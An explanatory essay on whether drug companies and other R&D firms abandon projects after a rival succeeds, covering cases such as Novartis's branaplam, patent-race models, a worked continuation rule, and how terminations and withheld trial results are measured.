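# Whether firms and scientists abandon a project after a rival succeeds: evidence from drug development and other R&D races

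## What it means to abandon a project after a rival succeeds

Companies and laboratories often work on the same problem, and when one of them solves it, the others have to decide what to do with their own projects. Novartis faced that decision with branaplam, a once-weekly oral drug for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a rare genetic disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. In mid-2021, branaplam was still in an early human trial. According to Figueiredo's *Novartis Stopping Work on Branaplam as Oral SMA Therapy*, three other treatments had already reached American patients within four years: Biogen's Spinraza, Roche's Evrysdi, and Zolgensma, a one-time gene therapy that Novartis itself sells. That July, Novartis stopped developing branaplam for SMA. In its *Community update* (2021), a letter to patients and their families, the company attributed the decision to "rapid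 advancements in the SMA treatment landscape" and said it was not driven by safety or efficacy.

Evrysdi works much like branaplam. Both drugs switch on a gene called SMN2 to make up for the broken gene that causes the disease, as pharmaphorum's *Novartis drops Huntington's drug on phase 2b data* explains. Roche's success supported the science behind branaplam by showing that an oral drug of this kind could treat SMA, but it hurt branaplam's commercial prospects because Roche now had the patients. Any rival's success can have both effects. The *discouragement effect* is the fall in a project's value because the rival has left less to win. The *learning effect* is the change in a firm's belief that its own project can work. The question here is which effect is stronger, and when. It comes up for cancer drugs and COVID-19 vaccines, biologists racing to publish the same protein structure, makers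 of disk drives, and lately AI developers whose best model is clearly behind the strongest one available.

### How a drug reaches the market

Most of the evidence comes from drug development, which proceeds in stages. In preclinical work, a company tests a compound in cells and animals. It then asks the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to start human trials. In Phase I, the company gives the compound to a small group of healthy people, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, it tests the drug in patients, sometimes several hundred of them, and gets the first real evidence of whether the drug works against the disease. It usually assigns those patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison group that gets a placebo or the existing treatment. In Phase III, the company tests safety and effectiveness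 on a much larger scale. If it is satisfied with the results, it applies for approval, and the FDA approves the drug, rejects it or keeps it under review.

Rao (2015), in *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, puts preclinical work and Phase I at one to two years each, Phase II at one to three, and Phase III, by far the most expensive phase, at three to six. In her data on the fifteen largest drug companies from 1995 to 2008, a final FDA decision took another year and a half on average.

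Most drug projects never reach approval. Rao quotes an industry figure of one approval for every 250 compounds that enter preclinical testing. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) uses a 2014 estimate that about 32% of projects in Phase II go on to Phase III and only 16% reach approval, which implies that roughly half of those that enter Phase III are approved. The estimate is old and the odds vary considerably between diseases, but it fits the familiar pattern that most projects fail in Phase II, when the drug's effectiveness is tested in patients.

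Drug projects fail mainly because the drug doesn't work well enough or is harmful. A review of 142 projects at AstraZeneca, which Krieger cites, traced about half of the safety failures in human trials to the drug's intended biological target and the rest to unintended effects elsewhere in the body. If blocking a certain protein is itself dangerous, every company whose drug blocks it has a problem, but if one company's molecule damages the liver through an unintended effect, its rivals may not be affected.

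Outright stops are less common in any one year than these odds suggest. About 87% of the Phase III projects in Rao's data continued each year, just under 8% filed for approval and 5% dropped out. Krieger finds that companies officially discontinued 1.2% of Phase II projects in an average quarter, or about 5% a year. Even if a rival's news doubled that rate, most projects would still be running a year later.

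### Why drugs are the best place to look

To see whether one firm's result changes another firm's plans, a researcher needs to know which projects existed, when each one moved forward or stopped, and when the result became known. In most industries this information is hard to get, since a software company, for example, can drop a product without outsiders learning it existed. Drug companies have to register their trials publicly, naming the compound and the disease, and they report discontinuations in press releases, financial filings and pipeline updates, which commercial databases collect. The stakes are also high enough that someone senior has to decide whether each project continues.

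Krieger adds that drug developers have little reason to wait for competitors' results, because waiting uses up patent life. They have usually committed to their own projects by the time a rival's result comes in. Demand for drugs also changes slowly, except during outbreaks of infectious disease. These features make drug development easy to study, but they hold less for software and AI, so the findings may not apply to other fields.

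The other great advantage is that a drug's market and its technology are distinct. The market is the disease, and the technology is the drug's mechanism, meaning its biological target and what it does to that target, such as blocking a particular receptor. The two don't match one to one, because in Krieger's data companies are trying more than ten mechanisms for the median disease and are pursuing 59% of mechanisms in more than one disease.

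A *same-market rival* is a competitor with a treatment for the same use. Roche's Evrysdi and Novartis's Zolgensma are same-market rivals, although Evrysdi changes how cells read an existing gene and Zolgensma is a gene therapy. A *same-technology rival* is a competitor whose treatment has the same target and action, as Evrysdi and branaplam do. Those two drugs were also meant for the same patients, but same-technology rivals can treat different diseases. Genentech's Avastin, which stops new blood vessels from forming, began as a cancer drug, and scientists later showed that the same action could help against a form of age-related blindness. A company developing a vessel-blocking drug for the eye could learn from Avastin's cancer trials without competing for cancer patients.

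This lets researchers separate the two effects. A rival's success should mostly reduce sales if it targets the same market with a different technology, and mostly provide information if it uses the same technology to treat another disease. When the rival shares both the market and the technology, the effects work in opposite directions, and data are needed to tell which is larger. The separation is imperfect because drugs classified as different technologies can still rely on the same idea. Zolgensma and Evrysdi, for example, both aim to give cells more of the protein that SMA patients lack, so the success of either is encouraging evidence for the other's approach.

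### What changes for the firm that is behind

A rival's success can change the chance that a firm's own project will work, the *remaining prize* (what the firm can still expect to earn if it succeeds after the rival), and the *remaining cost* (what it must still spend to finish). Roughly, the firm should continue if the chance of success times the remaining prize exceeds the remaining cost and it has no better use for the money. Money already spent should not affect this decision.

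Novartis cited two of the three, the prize and the cost. It conceded that branaplam "would not offer a highly differentiated treatment solution", and wrote that the wide availability of other treatments affected whether it could run the large trial needed for approval in a disease with few patients. People tend to overlook this effect on cost. Once good treatments exist, parents have little reason to enter a child in a trial of an unproven one. The new drug may also have to be compared with a working drug, and showing an improvement on that generally takes more patients than showing an improvement on a placebo. A rival's success can also lower costs, for example by showing which measure of benefit the FDA will accept, but it seems to have raised them for branaplam.

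### Stopping, slowing, redirecting, handing on

Carrying on as before is always possible. A firm that changes course has several ways to do it, and they leave very different traces.

*Termination* is a firm's decision to end a project, whether or not the firm announces it. On 29 March 2023, Johnson & Johnson announced in *Janssen Provides Portfolio Update* (2023) that it was ending its vaccine for older adults against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, in the middle of a Phase III trial. In Phase II, the vaccine had given 80% protection against lower respiratory infections, according to the company's *Janssen announces phase 2b data demonstrating its investigational RSV adult vaccine*. But Scrip (2023) reported that the company was about a year behind GSK and Pfizer, which both expected FDA decisions that May. Its rivals' lead was probably not the only reason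 it left. Fierce Biotech's *J&J scraps phase 3 RSV vaccine* describes the exit as part of a large overhaul of the company's infectious-disease unit, and BioPharma Dive reported that the company was cutting back hepatitis B research at about the same time. A company that wanted to stay in vaccines might have finished the trial, which was planned for more than 27,000 people.

Slowing down is much harder to see. A firm can postpone the next trial, recruit fewer patients or move its best people elsewhere without announcing anything. Krieger calls projects that never advance and never officially end "zombies". Among the Phase II projects that he could follow for long enough, companies discontinued 37% and moved 20% into Phase III within eight years, which leaves about 43% that did neither. Companies had surely abandoned many of these, but a study that counts only announced terminations will count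 them as active.

Redirecting means keeping the drug and changing its use. Novartis had found that branaplam also acts on the gene behind Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, and announced a Huntington's trial nine months before it stopped the SMA work (Novartis, 2020). Citeline's *Novartis Takes Huntington's Path With SMA Therapy Branaplam* linked the switch to Evrysdi's strong start in the United States. The Huntington's work ended after Novartis saw signs of neurological side effects and, as BioPharma Dive reported, concluded that a safer dose was very unlikely to slow the disease.

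Some redirections are much narrower. In October 2026 the biotech company Verdiva stopped a trial of a weight-loss pill after enrolling only eight patients. The trial was for people who had already lost weight on an injected drug from Novo Nordisk or Eli Lilly. BioSpace's *Verdiva ends mid-stage study of oral GLP-1 amid ‘market evolution’* reports that Verdiva will keep developing the pill for other weight-loss uses, so this would count as an abandonment in a tally of trials but not in a tally of drugs.

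Finally, a firm can sell or license the project to someone who values it more, or return it to the company it came from. In September 2026 Roche dropped a muscle-preserving drug, emugrobart, from its obesity pipeline and returned the rights to Chugai, the drug's originator, according to pharmaphorum's *Roche culls myostatin candidate from obesity pipeline* (2026). Roche had already stopped testing the drug in SMA that March because of its own disappointing results, so the case illustrates how a return works but is not evidence of a reaction to a rival. Another company may continue developing a drug that one abandons, so a firm's decision to drop a project and the project's fate are different things to measure.

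### When two firms stop for the same reason

Recording which firms quit after a rival's news does not show that the news made them quit, because two firms can quit one after the other when both projects relied on the same flawed science.

Cancer drugs aimed at TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a firm quit because of a rival's result, though the results here were failures rather than a success. Merck ended a late-stage melanoma study of its TIGIT drug in May 2024. Roche stopped a lung cancer study two months later, GSK and its partner iTeos dropped their drug in 2025, and Gilead and Arcus ended two lung cancer studies in April 2026. According to BioSpace's *Gilead, Arcus tumble again in TIGIT, triggering 2 trial culls*, Roche, GSK and Gilead each had poor results of their own to react to. Gilead and Arcus had also carried on for well over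 a year after the first two setbacks. Their rivals' failures may have made them quicker to give up when their own trials disappointed, but the dates alone can't establish that.

The same confusion arises after a rival succeeds. In August 2026 the German company BioNTech stopped a trial of a personalized cancer vaccine in colorectal cancer, one week after Merck and Moderna reported that their personalized vaccine worked in melanoma. According to BioSpace's *BioNTech halts mid-stage trial of personalized mRNA vaccine in colorectal cancer*, an independent board had advised BioNTech to stop because its vaccine was showing no benefit, and the trial had crossed its statistical threshold for futility as early as October 2025. A researcher who looked only at the dates would mistake the decision for discouragement.

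When members of a group behave alike, they may be influencing one another or just facing the same circumstances. Economists call the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem, after Charles Manski's 1993 work. Age is one shared circumstance. Projects that started together tend to produce results together, and Krieger finds that the rate of discontinuation climbs over roughly the first fifteen quarters of Phase II. He therefore compares each project with others of the same age and disease that had not just received a rival's bad news. Rao uses the FDA's decisions on rivals' drugs, which companies don't control, though she acknowledges that firms file only when they expect approval. She also notes that shared circumstances can make the discouragement effect look smaller than it is. For example, a discovery that makes trials easier for everybody would bring more approvals and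 also keep more competitors in the race.

Companies' own explanations help somewhat in identifying why they abandoned a project. After Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited the competitor's failure. Few statements are that clear, and many give two reasons. Merck (2017), for example, dropped two hepatitis C combinations because of both its own Phase II data and "the growing number of treatment options".

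Sometimes the two reasons can't be separated even in principle. In July 2026 Agios abandoned a sickle-cell drug whose best dose had raised hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, in 47% of patients, against 33% on placebo. BioSpace's *Agios axes next-gen sickle cell candidate after it fails to best* reports that the drug had missed the company's bar for continuing and did not stand out from Novo Nordisk's drug of the same type, or from another that Agios already had under FDA review. The data were Agios's own, but how weak they looked depended partly on what Novo Nordisk had already achieved. Calling such a stop a reaction implies that Agios would have continued, at least for longer, if Novo Nordisk's drug had failed, which can't be observed.

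## Models of a race in which a rival's success carries information

An economist can use a mathematical model to compare a decision like Agios's when the rival succeeds and when it fails. Since around 1980, economists have modeled research as a race in which firms spend money to reach the same discovery first, and much of that work is about when the firm that is behind should give up. In the early models, every firm already knows that the technology works, so firms learn nothing about that from a rival's success. These models isolate the discouraging effect of a rival's success, which is very strong on its own.

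### When everyone knows the technology works

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004), a chapter of a game theory textbook, gives an example that can be solved by hand. Two firms take turns moving toward a finish line. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4, so moving faster costs more per step. The first firm to reach the line wins a prize worth between 6 and 7, and the other gets nothing.

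Suppose firm A is two steps from finishing, firm B is three steps away, and it is B's turn. If B takes two steps, it spends 4 and still needs one more, and A can then take two steps and win at a profit. A can do the same if B takes only one step. B loses either way, so it should give up, even though it is only one step behind and has the next move. A then finishes one step at a time and pays 2 instead of 4.

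B stays out because A could afford to speed up if B competed. If A's lenders capped its costs at 3, A couldn't pay for the double step, and B could overtake it for a total of 5 and still profit. Osborne's example simplifies a model from Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that luck in research isn't enough by itself to give the follower a reason to continue. In their model, two firms pay the same cost per month to look for a discovery, and the first to make it gets a patent. The firms are identical except that one started a little earlier. A firm's *hazard rate*, the chance that it makes the discovery in the next moment given that it hasn't yet, rises with the time it has spent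 on research. One firm alone would make money on average, but if both continued until one of them made the discovery, both would lose money on average.

At first, neither firm has enough experience to expect a profit while the other is also in the race. As a firm gains experience, it reaches a point where it can expect a profit from continuing to the end, even against an active rival. The firm that started earlier reaches this point first, because both gain experience at the same speed. From then on it will stay whatever the follower does, and the follower, still short of its own break-even point, would expect a loss and quit. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower quits immediately rather than spend money that would only delay its exit.

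Economists call this result *epsilon-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, because it holds however small the lead is. The follower quits even if its chance of winning the patent would have been almost as good as the leader's, because it has no way to become the more likely winner.

The result no longer holds if the follower can get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this might happen. Research may have a preliminary stage, and a follower who finishes that stage first can become the leader and even drive the other firm out. A firm may also see its rival's efforts only after a delay, so a follower that is only slightly behind has time to catch up before the leader reacts. In their version with delays, a firm two or more steps behind drops out, while a firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes does research at full speed. As the delay approaches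 zero, any lead is again enough to make the follower drop out.

People in a laboratory show a weaker form of the same pattern. Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired volunteers to invest in simulated patent races, where each could see the other's position. Tied players invested most, leaders less, and followers least. Drug development looks even less like epsilon-preemption, since many companies keep working on the same disease at once. Either companies ignore their rivals' leads, or the model leaves out something that makes it worthwhile to continue from behind.

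### When nobody knows whether it will work

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about the technology to the race. The firms don't know the true hazard rate, so the problem may be easier or harder than they think. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the follower falls further behind and is less likely to win (the discouragement effect). But the rival's success may also mean the problem is easier than the follower feared (the learning effect). In Choi's model, either effect can be larger.

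Later writers sometimes describe Choi's result as if the effect of learning from a rival's success always outweighed the effect of falling behind. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, summarizes it as the follower speeding up where epsilon-preemption predicts it would drop out. Choi's own summary is that a firm will be "ambivalent" about a rival's success, which is more useful because it leaves the net effect to be measured.

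A rush of research after a rival's move can occur even if firms have learned nothing about whether the technology works. In Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (1999), two firms each hold the option to start a research project, and waiting is valuable because the patent's future value is uncertain. Once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits, so it may start at once too. Weeds offers this as an alternative to Choi's explanation of sudden waves of research. The model is less informative about what happens after a rival succeeds, because its firms react to a rival starting research.

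A lack of success is also informative. In the simplest model, the technology either works, in which case each firm has the same constant hazard rate of success, λ (lambda), or does not work at all. If two firms have tried for a time t and neither has succeeded, their odds that the technology works are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−2λt), the chance that both would have failed so far if it worked. For example, if both firms start out two-thirds confident (odds of 2 to 1) and λ is 0.2 a year, their confidence falls to about 38% after three years without a success. A firm working alone would still be at about 52%, because it would have seen only half as much failure.

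Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, let firms in such a race choose how much to spend. As time passes without a success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave. Adding competitors makes each firm spend more at any given level of confidence, but it also makes confidence fall faster, so more competition doesn't always mean more research. Hussain traces the firms' exit to the fixed cost of staying in the race. Without that cost, they would shrink their projects but have no reason to end them. This could help explain Krieger's "zombies", since a company pays very little to keep an idle project on its books.

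Two firms in this position may stop at about the same time, without either reacting to a success, because both have seen the same lack of results. If they also have private information, one can learn from the other's exit. Moscarini and Squintani (2003), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, model firms that each have their own evidence about a project and can see only whether the other is still in. While the rival stays, a firm assumes that the rival has reasons for optimism. When the rival quits, the firm drops that assumption, and if the two had similar evidence, it quits immediately and regrets not having done so earlier. Their example is the Japanese consortium that tried to build "fifth-generation" computers. When it abandoned the technology, American and British firms followed.

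*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) uses the same kind of model to show that knowing more can make a firm lose more often. An established firm and a startup are identical except that the established firm has better evidence about whether an innovation is feasible. Each firm sees immediately if the other quits. If each worked alone, the established firm would succeed more often. When they compete, there is an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more, and this is the only equilibrium when the information gap is large enough.

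Suppose, for example, that an innovation has an even chance of being feasible, that the established firm's private test is right 90% of the time, and that the startup's is right 60% of the time. Research is worth paying for as long as the chance of feasibility is above 12%. The established firm's test comes back negative and the startup's comes back positive. The established firm puts the chance at 10% and leaves. The startup had put it at 60%, but it infers the negative test from the exit and lowers its estimate to about 14%, which is still high enough to continue. If the established firm had known about the startup's positive test, it would also have estimated 14% and stayed. Waiting to find out wasn't worthwhile, because the startup would have revealed its result too late. Since the startup learns from its rival but the rival doesn't learn from the startup, the startup is sometimes alone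 in the race when the innovation turns out to be feasible.

Any trailing firm that stays in after a better-informed competitor leaves can look reckless when it is only combining two pieces of evidence. Awaya and Krishna make this point about startup founders who seem overconfident. The startup does sometimes regret staying too long, which never happens to the established firm.

### Who should hear about a leader's progress

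Someone who wants the problem solved, such as a foundation offering a prize, may be able to choose what the contestants know about one another. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study a two-stage contest in which the organizer sees when a contestant finishes the first stage and decides whether and when to announce it. The Netflix Prize worked somewhat like this. Netflix wanted a 10% improvement on its own algorithm for predicting film ratings and offered a first progress prize for a 1% improvement.

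If everyone knows that the goal is attainable, announcing that somebody is ahead only tells the others that they are less likely to win. Secrecy also has a drawback in that case, because contestants who hear nothing gradually come to suspect that someone has already passed them. If the contestants doubt that the goal is attainable, news that someone has finished the first stage can keep them from giving up. Bimpikis and colleagues find that a contest organizer can do best by withholding news of progress for a while and then releasing it. A regulator approving drugs can't delay the news in this way, but the model implies that the same announcement can encourage or discourage the other firms, depending on how much they doubted beforehand that the goal was attainable.

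### A rule for continuing, with numbers

These models involve firms that anticipate each other's moves over long periods. Simply comparing the expected prize with the remaining cost keeps the main trade-off. Let p be a firm's belief that the technical approach it shares with its rival works, and s its own chance of success if the approach does work. V is the prize that it expects if it succeeds, and c is its remaining cost. The firm should continue if

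p × s × V > c

Krieger models a drug company's choice in a broadly similar way, as a decision tree. The chance of success is split into p and s because a rival's success is evidence about the approach but not necessarily about the firm's own product.

A firm has p = 0.4, s = 0.5, V = 60 and c = 10, with V and c in tens of millions of dollars. Its expected prize is 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 12, which is more than 10, so it continues. If a rival then succeeds with the same approach, the firm learns that the approach works. This raises p to 1, and the firm's expected prize becomes half of whatever the rival has left for it. The table shows three cases, first with the original cost and then with a cost of 12.

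| Remaining prize | Expected prize | If the remaining cost is 10 | If the remaining cost is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | Continues, keener than before | Continues |
| 22 | 11 | Continues, less keen than before | Stops |
| 15 | 7.5 | Stops | Stops |

If the remaining cost is 10 and the expected prize was 12 before the rival succeeded, the firm's decision depends on the size of the remaining prize. The expected prize is now 0.5 times the remaining prize. When the remaining prize is above 24, the firm has a stronger incentive to continue than before. When it is below 20, the expected prize is less than the remaining cost, so the firm stops. Between 20 and 24, the firm is worse off than before but should still finish.

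Since s cancels from both sides of the comparison, the threshold for being keener is 24, which is 0.4 times the original prize of 60. The firm gains from its rival's success if the share of the prize that survives is larger than the probability it had given the approach of working. A firm that was already 90% sure would need to keep more than 90% of its prize, so it would lose from almost any rival's success.

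The rival's success can also bring in new firms. Suppose another firm was only 30% confident, with everything else the same. Its expected prize was 9, so it stayed out. If a rival's success leaves a prize of 22, this firm's expected prize rises to 11, and it should now start. The firm that was 40% confident also has an expected prize of 11 after the news, down from 12, so it becomes less keen.

The cost could rise from 10 to 12 because a firm has to test the new product against a treatment that works. The firm with a remaining prize of 22 then drops out, because the 11 it would have earned covers the original cost but not the new one. The firm with 30 stays, with a margin of 3. A researcher who saw only that the middle firm left might attribute this to lost sales, but at the original cost the firm would have continued despite them.

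The rule treats the remaining cost as a single payment. Firms usually pay in stages and can stop if the next result is bad, which makes continuing somewhat more attractive than the rule implies. Few firms have reliable numbers for p and s. A bigger problem for outside researchers is that a count of terminations includes only firms that cross the threshold. It misses firms that become more or less keen on a project but continue it.

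### Assumptions that change the answer

The rule's results depend heavily on what second place is worth. In the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues the loser gets nothing, so once a rival has made the final discovery, learning from its success can't make it worthwhile to continue. Choi's model therefore has the rival succeed at an intermediate stage, when the main prize is still available. Hussain notes that economists sometimes add a consolation prize for the loser, to represent a patent that others can invent around. Second place is worth more than that in markets where doctors and patients want several treatments.

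The value of the prize may also be uncertain. *Fighting for Lemons* models contests with several rounds in which players have private information about what the prize is worth. Losing a round suggests that the rival values the prize highly, which encourages a player who wasn't sure it was worth winning. In the rule, a rival's success could therefore raise V while competition lowers it.

The firm's decision depends just as much on how much technical risk the two projects share. The example assumed that the rival's success raised p from 0.4 to 1, which is right only if both projects depend on exactly the same uncertain idea. If they overlap partly and p rises to 0.6, the firm is keener to continue only if its remaining prize is above 40, and it stops if the prize is below about 33. The firm with a remaining prize of 30, which was keener in the table, now has an expected prize of 18 and quits.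 If the projects share no risk, p stays at 0.4 and the firm stops once its prize falls below 50, a loss of one-sixth, compared with two-thirds when the risk is fully shared.

Firms can learn from a rival's success only if they know about it. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a model of two firms testing the same technology, starts from the observation that a company may miss both a competitor's breakthrough and its silent exit. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2016) model a two-stage race in which firms can hide a first-stage success. A firm that succeeds early announces its success and gets the credit. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, because its rival will soon give up and leave the second stage to it. A firm that still has no success after long enough quits. The encouragement that Choi describes therefore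 happens only early in the race, and firms that quit later may be abandoning a problem their rival has already solved.

An announcement also has to be credible. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, of the University of Utah, announced that they had produced energy from nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain reports that they hadn't verified their experiment and were worried about a rival team in Italy. Other scientists rushed to reproduce the result, most of them failed, and research tapered off. Suppose the firm in the example thinks an announcement like this is four times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't. Its p rises from 0.4 to about 0.73, not to 1. With a remaining prize of 30, its expected prize is then about 11, so it continues, but with less incentive than before the announcement.

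## How terminations and their reasons are measured

Outsiders can see which projects a firm announced, when each one moved to the next phase and, sometimes, when it stopped, but they cannot see the beliefs and expected earnings that the models depend on. Most of the project information comes from commercial databases that drug companies also use to monitor competitors.

### Rebuilding a project's history

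Krieger used the Cortellis database, which covered 64,067 drugs in May 2016. Its curators link each step in a drug's development to the document that reported it. Adis R&D Insight, which Rao used, and Pharmaprojects are similar databases.

A researcher uses the dated steps to build a history of each project, meaning one drug for one disease. Suppose a company starts a Phase II trial of a psoriasis drug in April 2005 and announces in November 2008 that it has dropped the drug. Krieger's data would have one row for each quarter of that period, and the last row would show a termination. If the company was also testing the drug in Crohn's disease, that would be a separate project. About a third of the drugs that reached Phase II had Phase II trials in more than one disease. Krieger's data cover 10,639 projects from 6,183 drugs between 1997 and 2014.

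The researcher also has to decide which projects are rivals, and the databases' labels aren't good enough for that. Cortellis lists liver disease and liver cirrhosis separately, though drugs for the two probably compete. Krieger had a professional medical biller translate the labels into standard diagnosis codes. Rao merged some labels by hand, such as "Type-1 diabetes" and "Type-1 diabetes mellitus". Technology is harder to classify, because about 30% of Krieger's projects have no recorded target and action. The researcher can therefore mistake a rival using the same technology for one using a different technology.

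ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, covers trials rather than projects. A trial's sponsor, usually the company or university running it, must register most Phase II and III trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor normally has to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A sponsor that stops a trial early changes the trial's status and can enter the reason in a separate field.

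Companies usually end a project without stopping a trial early. Krieger notes that only a small fraction of discontinuation announcements follow a prematurely terminated trial. More often the trial runs to its planned end, the company looks at the results, and it never starts the next trial. A researcher who counts stopped trials will therefore miss most abandoned projects and wrongly count cases like Verdiva's weight-loss pill as abandoned.

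### Projects that never officially end

Termination records do not reliably show when a company loses interest in a project. Krieger's main analysis counts a project as terminated only if the company announced its termination or the Cortellis database coded it as discontinued. He then repeats the analysis with a broader definition that also counts "zombies", projects for which the company never reported further development.

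The broader definition raises the measured termination rate from 1.2% to 4% a quarter, or from about one project in 21 to about one in seven a year. The share of projects that companies terminated within eight years of entering Phase II rises proportionally less, from 37% to 51%. The quarterly rate rises more because counting a dead project as active can add years of apparent survival to the data.

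Excluding the 20% that moved into Phase III, nearly 30% of the projects had neither ended nor advanced, even under the broader definition. Rao's data also include projects that stayed open for a long time. Companies spent an average of 4.6 years in Phase III, but some projects lasted more than ten, and a few of those were probably records that nobody had closed.

The two definitions could also give different answers about how firms react to rivals. Suppose a company lets a project lapse, then uses a competitor's failure two years later as an occasion to remove it from its pipeline chart. The official record would show a termination right after the competitor's failure, although the company made the decision two years earlier. Krieger repeated his analysis with the broader definition to check for this and got very similar results, but his check covered only reactions to rivals' failures. After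 a rival's success, a discouraged company might be more inclined to let a project lapse without an announcement, in which case the official count would understate the discouragement effect.

Krieger finds that large companies left projects in limbo about as often as smaller ones, although small companies might be expected to do so less, since a company with a single drug can hardly hide its end from investors. Companies that had developed at least ten projects officially terminated 33% of their Phase II projects, and smaller companies terminated 29%. Both figures are below the overall 37%, so he must have calculated them on a different base.

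### What companies give as the reason

Companies most often attribute ending a project to disappointing efficacy or safety, according to Krieger. They rarely mention a competitor's results, and their wording can obscure a competitor's role even when it clearly mattered. NewLink Genetics cited the failure of Incyte's epacadostat in its explanation. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of a similar drug after that failure, but cited "emerging data on the IDO pathway" (IDO is the enzyme these drugs block). A keyword search would probably classify NewLink's reason as competition and Bristol-Myers Squibb's as science, though both companies were responding to the same failure.

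Phrases such as "business reasons" and "pipeline prioritization" are the hardest to interpret. They may be accurate, but a company that still hopes to sell a drug with weak results could also use them to avoid saying that the drug performed poorly. An acquirer could use the same phrases when it closes a project because the project competes with its own product.

Conversely, a company may cite weak results when the market is also part of the reason, as Agios did with its sickle-cell drug. A report of slow enrollment can hide the effect of competition too. If Novartis had started its large trial of branaplam and struggled to find patients who still needed a treatment, it could truthfully have given slow enrollment as the reason for stopping.

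### What companies withhold after a rival's approval

One way to check a company's explanation is to look at the trial's results, but these are often unavailable. The FDA publishes trial summaries only for drugs it approves. Sponsors of most trials must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* cites a tracker run by an Oxford University team, which calculated that the FDA could have imposed at least $37 billion in fines, though the agency had collected none at that point.

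Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a firm 13% less likely to report its trial results. She describes the method in detail in an earlier version, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022).

Kao took Phase II and III trials that started in 2007 or later and ended by 2019, and matched each to the diseases it covered. She then identified approvals of competing drugs with priority review, a status the FDA gives to drugs likely to be a significant improvement on existing treatments. For each disease with such an approval, she compared the change in reporting afterwards with the change in diseases that had not yet had one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects all diseases alike. She also adjusted for each trial's phase, length and size, the sponsor's experience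 and the number of people with the disease.

The comparison works only if firms cannot predict the approval date well enough to act on it beforehand. Kao points out that priority reviews took 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74 days. She also found that reporting followed similar trends in both groups of diseases before the approvals and diverged within two years after them.

About 41% of company-funded trials had results on the registry within two years of finishing. A competitor's approval lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 13%. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a range of about 2.5 to 8 points. Companies that did report took about 5% longer to do so.

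Kao counts trials as affected if they started after the approval, so the drop in reporting doesn't come mainly from companies changing their minds about trials already under way. An approval could also change which projects companies start, but the later projects don't seem to be weaker ones with fewer good results to post, since trials begun after an approval were about as likely as others to lead to the next stage. Companies seem to withhold good results as well as bad ones, because reporting fell by about six points both for trials that led to the next stage and for those that didn't, although the estimate for the successful trials is less certain.

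Companies have reasons to withhold both good and bad results. Bad results can hurt sales, and good ones can help a rival with a similar drug. Results that come out before a company files a patent on a new use can also help rivals challenge that patent.

The working paper also estimates that, without the effect of competition, companies would have reported another 1,374 trials, representing $20.6 billion of investment. This estimate should be treated with caution because Kao applied the 13% drop to every affected trial. That percentage is relative to the 41% of trials that would have been reported without competition. Using the 5.3-percentage-point drop instead gives about 560 trials and a little over $8 billion.

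Kao measured whether companies posted results, not whether they announced terminations. If a rival's success makes companies as reluctant to announce terminations as to post results, studies that count announcements will understate its effect on terminations. Suppose companies in some group of diseases normally end 100 projects a year and announce 80 of them. If rivals' approvals raise the number ended to 115 but reduce the share announced by 13%, from 80% to just under 70%, companies will still announce about 80, and a researcher counting announcements will wrongly conclude that the approvals had no effect.

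Press releases and financial filings probably catch some terminations that the registry misses, so the distortion may be smaller. It would still tend to hide discouragement, and it would be worst in diseases where a rival has just won, where missing results also make the stated reasons harder to check. Kao finds that sponsors in more crowded diseases are less likely to register their trials on time, so records of when a project began may also be less reliable.

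Changes in reporting rules also complicate measurement. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues find that a 2017 rule on reporting trial results led companies to post more results, and to post them sooner. A researcher comparing the years before and after 2017 could mistake better reporting for a change in what companies did with their projects.

### What a convincing study needs

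A convincing study of reactions to a rival's success needs the exact date competitors learned of it. Failures are easier to date because a company usually announces a termination once. Krieger notes that good news may come out over several announcements, and an approval is often the last of them. If a researcher dates GSK's and Pfizer's success with RSV vaccines from their approvals, Johnson & Johnson's exit appears to come before the success that may have helped cause it.

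The study also needs comparable projects that received no such news, and these can be scarce. For 95% of the projects in Krieger's data, a rival with a different technology eventually failed in the same disease. In any given quarter, more than half of projects had a rival fail this way within the previous two quarters. Approvals are rarer, but each one is news for every project in the disease at once, so the comparison has to come from other diseases, as in Kao's study, or from the same disease at an earlier time. Either may differ in ways the researcher can't see.

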